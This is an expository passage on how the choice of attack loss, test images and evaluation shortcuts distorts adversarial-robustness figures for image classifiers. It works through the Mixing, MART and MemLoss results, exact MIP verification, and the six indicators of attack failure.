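A weak loss overestimates the robustness of some models much more than others. Its figures can therefore rank models wrongly or misstate how much a defence helps, which would not happen if the overestimate were the same for every model. The case for low-compute attacks assumes that such errors are small.

### A model that falls from first place to fifth

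Mixing, one of ten CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues took from the RobustBench leaderboard, combines an accurate classifier with a robust one. It has the highest robust accuracy of the ten under PGD on cross-entropy, but not under stronger attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for the top five models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack | 17 attacks in sequence |
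|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 74.96% (1) | 68.06% (3) | 67.07% (5) |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 73.98% (2) | 71.10% (1) | 71.00% (1) |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60% (3) | 70.70% (2) | 70.56% (2) |
| WideResNet-28-10, first version | 70.65% (4) | 67.75% (4) | 67.57% (3) |
| WideResNet-28-10, second version | 70.31% (5) | 67.31% (5) | 67.20% (4) |

The last column gives the worst result for each image after starting with PMA, the two-stage attack on the probability margin, and adding 16 other attacks one at a time. Mixing's fall from third to fifth depends on small differences, since only 13 of the 10,000 test images separate fourth place from fifth. Its fall from first to third is much clearer and comes from the choice of loss, because PGD already puts Mixing third when it uses DLR, the margin or the probability margin instead of cross-entropy.

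Such reversals are rare among these models. Xie and colleagues tested 29 models, which form 128 pairs when models are compared only with others for the same dataset. PGD on cross-entropy orders five of these pairs differently from AutoAttack. Two of the five involve Mixing, and the models in the other three differ by at most 1.4 points under AutoAttack. PGD on the probability margin leaves accuracy about 0.8 points higher than AutoAttack does on average, but it orders all 128 pairs the same way, so a single attack with a good loss would have been enough to rank these models.

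However, the models came from the top of a leaderboard ranked by AutoAttack. A model that resists only cross-entropy attacks would rarely rank that high, so reversals are probably more common among new defences than in this sample.

Disagreement between attacks can also show which figures to distrust. PGD on cross-entropy left Mixing's accuracy 6.9 points higher than AutoAttack did, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 points for the other nine CIFAR-10 models. The 17 attacks lowered Mixing's accuracy 0.99 points below AutoAttack's result, compared with at most 0.18 points for the others. The first gap alone would have given an evaluator reason to test Mixing further.

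### How much MART improves on plain adversarial training

A weak attack can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. MART, for example, is adversarial training that gives more weight to the images the network misclassifies. The table shows how often each attack fooled two ResNet-34 networks in the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255. They label the margin attack C&W.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | MART | MART's apparent gain |
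|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 56.55% | 48.47% | 8.1 points |
| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 7.9 points |
| Margin attack | 56.28% | 53.70% | 2.6 points |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 4.4 points |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 3.6 points |

MART helps under every attack, but its gain under AutoAttack is less than half its gain under PGD. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD missed 2.2 points of errors on the plain network and 6.6 on the MART network, which made the gain look larger. The margin attack missed 2.4 points on the plain network and 1.4 on the MART network, so it made the gain look smaller than AutoAttack did.

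Even AutoAttack's estimate of the difference, 3.6 points, could be too high or too low, because each robust accuracy is an upper bound and the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on the true difference.

The distortion is even greater in the 2-norm, where MART leads by 21.7 points under the attack labelled C&W but by 4.6 under SDM. The C&W attack's search was already suspect in that norm because larger budgets hardly helped it.

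*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in smaller ResNet-18 networks. MART's lead over plain adversarial training was 4.5 points under PGD on cross-entropy, 0.5 under PGD on the margin and 1.4 under AutoAttack. On unaltered images, MART was 4.3 points less accurate than plain adversarial training. It was 1.0 point better than TRADES under PGD on cross-entropy, but 1.6 points worse under AutoAttack.

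Some gains shrink much less when the attack changes. MemLoss, the new method in the same paper, reuses adversarial images from earlier in training. Adding it to TRADES improved robust accuracy by 1.3 points under PGD with cross-entropy loss, and by 1.0 points under both PGD with margin loss and AutoAttack.

### Why some training methods look better under cross-entropy

Learning to resist the attack used in training can't explain MART's extra advantage under PGD, because plain adversarial training also uses examples from PGD on cross-entropy.

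A more likely reason is that MART's training loss penalises a high probability for the leading wrong class, as well as a low probability for the correct class. A network can reduce the penalty on the leading wrong class by spreading probability over several wrong classes. A cross-entropy attack can then reach a high loss without causing a misclassification.

This explanation is an inference from the loss, and neither group tested it. But it fits Ma and colleagues' experiment with label smoothing. Label smoothing also spreads probability over the wrong classes, and it improved accuracy under PGD but not under margin decomposition. To test the explanation for MART, an evaluator could look at the images on which PGD fails and AutoAttack succeeds, and count the rival classes that are close together where PGD stops.

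Developers can add to the bias when they choose which version of a network to keep. Mahdi and colleagues saved the version of each network that did best against 20-step PGD during training. If some versions resist cross-entropy attacks without being more robust, this rule favours them. Mahdi and colleagues also used the test set to choose, which tends to inflate the chosen version's PGD score.

### What agreement between strong attacks proves

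The differences between strong attacks are much smaller. On the nine CIFAR-10 models other than Mixing, the 17 attacks together left accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure, with an average difference of 0.11 points, or 11 test images. After the first five attacks, the remaining 12 lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.05 points on any of the nine models. On Mixing, they lowered it by a further 0.51 points, and the fifteenth attack still found new errors.

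A figure that stops falling is more credible, but all 17 attacks follow the model's gradients, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could stop every one of them. The sequence doesn't include Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

Attacks with different losses can agree on a robustness figure that is too high. *Indicators of Attack Failure* tested a defence that applies random transformations to each image before classifying it. APGD left 12% accuracy with either cross-entropy or DLR, but averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced it to zero. The two losses had given the same figure because the same noise disrupted both attacks.

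Running an attack for more steps can also create false confidence. Mahdi and colleagues checked a MemLoss network for misleading gradients by running PGD for longer. Accuracy fell only from 52.23% with 40 steps to 52.10% with 1,000, and 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 51.82%. They concluded that the attack was close to its full strength. The results suggest this is true of PGD on cross-entropy, but other attacks would probably have lowered accuracy further. On the MemLoss network in their main results, which they trained for longer, AutoAttack left 49.79% accuracy, compared with 52.97% for PGD with five restarts.

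### How many inputs an attack misses when the truth is known

For small networks, researchers can compute the true robust accuracy and compare it with an attack's estimate. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) frames whether an adversarial example exists as a problem that standard optimisation software can solve exactly.

Their method works for networks built from linear operations and ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Let v be the value entering a unit and w the value leaving it. If v must lie between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the unit is equivalent to four inequalities and a switch a, which is either 0 or 1:

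w ≥ 0

w ≥ v

w ≤ u × a

w ≤ v − l × (1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third inequalities force w to be 0, and when a is 1, the second and fourth force w to equal v. The limit on each pixel is also a pair of linear inequalities. The software searches for an allowed image and a setting of the switches that give some wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. If it proves that no such image exists, the original image is robust.

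Trying every combination of switches would take far too long. But most units stay on or stay off under small changes to an image, so they need no switch. In one convolutional network with 4,804 units, only about 121 per image could change state, and checking each image took 3.5 seconds on average.

The table gives the results for handwritten digits in the five cases where the method settled every test image. Budgets are in the infinity-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and that have an adversarial example.

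| Network | Budget | Error before attack | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

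PGD's error rate was within a percentage point of the true rate at the smallest budget, but almost ten points too low at the largest. PGD also missed at least 15% of the vulnerable images on one CIFAR-10 network and 18% on another, although the software ran out of time on a few images there.

These results don't show how many errors AutoAttack or PMA misses on today's leading models. They cover one PGD attack, and the convolutional networks in the table were trained with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove. The same architecture was much harder to analyse after ordinary adversarial training. About 546 of its units could change state, each image took 136 seconds, and the true error could be narrowed only to between 4.21% and 7.21%. The largest network in the study had about 107,000 units. The true error of the large adversarially trained models on leaderboards is therefore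 still unknown, and evaluators can only compare attacks with each other.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was close to the edge of the budget. With a slightly larger budget, PGD would probably have succeeded on many of these images. Testing several budgets is therefore more informative than testing only 8/255, because if many images have their nearest adversarial example just beyond that limit, the model's accuracy will fall quickly as the budget grows.

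### Six signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator who cannot determine a model's true robustness can still check whether the attack worked properly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* defines six automatic checks for this, each with a remedy.

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Substitute a usable derivative for the faulty component |
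| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | An earlier point fooled the model but the final one does not | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself | Attack every component of the defence |
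| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks before the attack, and they need only a few images. The next three follow the attack. If none gives a warning and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the perturbation budget. An adversarial example then certainly exists, so any failure is due to the search.

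These checks were applied to published defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images for three of them. The second and third can reject suspicious images.

| Defence | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% | 1% |
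| Deep Neural Rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Cross-entropy fails badly on the first defence and DLR on the second. On the third, images unlike the training data get nearly equal scores for every class, so DLR's denominator becomes extremely small and the loss stops being useful. An evaluator who had chosen only one of these losses in advance would have greatly overestimated the robustness of at least one defence. In all three cases, the weaker loss failed the unconstrained check on some images.

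The checks also give a warning when a repaired attack can still be improved. Against the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, the repaired attack reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two warnings remained. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken one version of this defence almost completely, using an attack that averaged across ten times as many random copies of the image.

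The unconstrained check is less useful for estimating how wrong a figure is. The paper reports APGD results for six more published models and calls all six evaluations unreliable, because the check failed on at least two of ten images for each. For one model the concern seems justified, since APGD left 90% accuracy with both losses and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. But the list also includes a network by Rebuffi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues tested two networks from that group, possibly including the same one, and 17 attacks brought their accuracy only 0.07 and 0.16 points below AutoAttack's figures. An unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, in regions that an attack with a budget of 8/255 never reaches. A failed check is therefore a good reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't prove that the original figure was badly wrong.

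A test that passes all six checks can still miss errors. The paper compares its method to software testing, which finds known kinds of fault but can't prove that a program has no faults.

### How the choice of images changes the result

The choice of test images can matter more than the choice of attack. Xie and colleagues built a set of a million web images from a collection of captioned pictures, removing placeholders and icons and keeping the images that a statistical measure rated least unusual. They then tested the five leading ImageNet models on this set.

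The web images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured what they call relative robustness. They treated the model's prediction for the unaltered image as correct and counted an attack as successful if it changed that prediction. Under PMA, relative robustness was above 59% for all five models on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the web images.

AutoAttack was run only on a random sample of 10,000 web images. The table compares that sample with the ImageNet test set, giving relative robustness for the web images and ordinary robust accuracy for ImageNet.

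| Model | ImageNet, PGD on cross-entropy | ImageNet, AutoAttack | Web, PGD on cross-entropy | Web, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing (ImageNet version) | 67.55% | 58.31% | 29.46% | 16.64% |
| Swin-L | 59.47% | 57.26% | 20.66% | 16.30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 56.42% | 20.26% | 16.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.87% | 55.86% | 22.76% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 57.26% | 54.30% | 22.24% | 16.54% |

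On the web images, Mixing again looks far better under PGD on cross-entropy, where it leads by 6.7 points, than under AutoAttack, where it is third. The loss of that lead matters more than the third place, because only 1.3 points separate the five models under AutoAttack and each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4.

The choice of loss also matters more on the web images than on ImageNet. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD on cross-entropy overstated the robustness of the four other models by 2.0 to 3.0 points on ImageNet and by 3.5 to 5.7 points on the web sample.

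Xie and colleagues take the fall from 59% to 19% as evidence that the models are more vulnerable in broader use than standard tests suggest. This is plausible, but many of the web images may show nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes. The model must still choose a class, and a small change to the image can easily switch its choice from one poor option to another. The switch might not matter to a user, since the original answer was also wrong. Labelling a few thousand of the images by hand would show how much of the fall remains when the model's first answer is correct.

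### What evaluators do in practice

RobustBench gives developers a common test. By 2022, according to *Indicators of Attack Failure*, the benchmark ran AutoAttack automatically on submitted models and flagged a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. The paper notes that this flag can miss a flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is difficult and takes a lot of computation. AutoAttack had also begun to warn users about random outputs and zero gradients.

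Researchers with limited computing power still shorten the test. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) leaves out FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-distance attack, on the grounds that it is much less effective on the models in question. Wang also reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang lists one of the remaining attacks as APGD on DLR without saying whether it is the targeted version. If it isn't, the test also omits the AutoAttack attack that was strongest on most of the models Croce and Hein studied.

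Wang estimates that the shorter test makes robust accuracy about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench, and argues that comparisons remain fair because every model faces the same settings. That holds if the test misses equally many errors on each model, but identical settings don't guarantee this. In the MART results, PGD missed three times as many errors on one network as on the other.

Equal treatment is especially doubtful here because the new defence is harder to attack than the original models. It replaces a network's final layer with one that compares each image to a typical example of every class, and it partly computes those examples from the other images in the same batch. A small change to an image can make the examples change abruptly, which misleads gradient attacks. To address this, Wang attacks two smoother substitutes, tests the resulting images on the real system, and also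 runs Square Attack. This is much better than relying on the system's own gradients, but an image that fools a substitute may not fool the real system. The original models don't mislead gradient attacks in this way, so part of the reported gain of 0.4 to 5.6 points could come from attacks missing images that would fool the new defence.

The smaller image sample adds another source of error. The 0.4-point gain on a CIFAR-100 model is about ten of the 2,500 test images. For what appears to be another of the CIFAR-100 networks, Wang reports 38.6% robust accuracy before adding the new defence, while Xie and colleagues report 39.20% under the full AutoAttack. Wang's shorter attack should have given the higher accuracy, so the choice of images probably changed this result more than the missing steps did.
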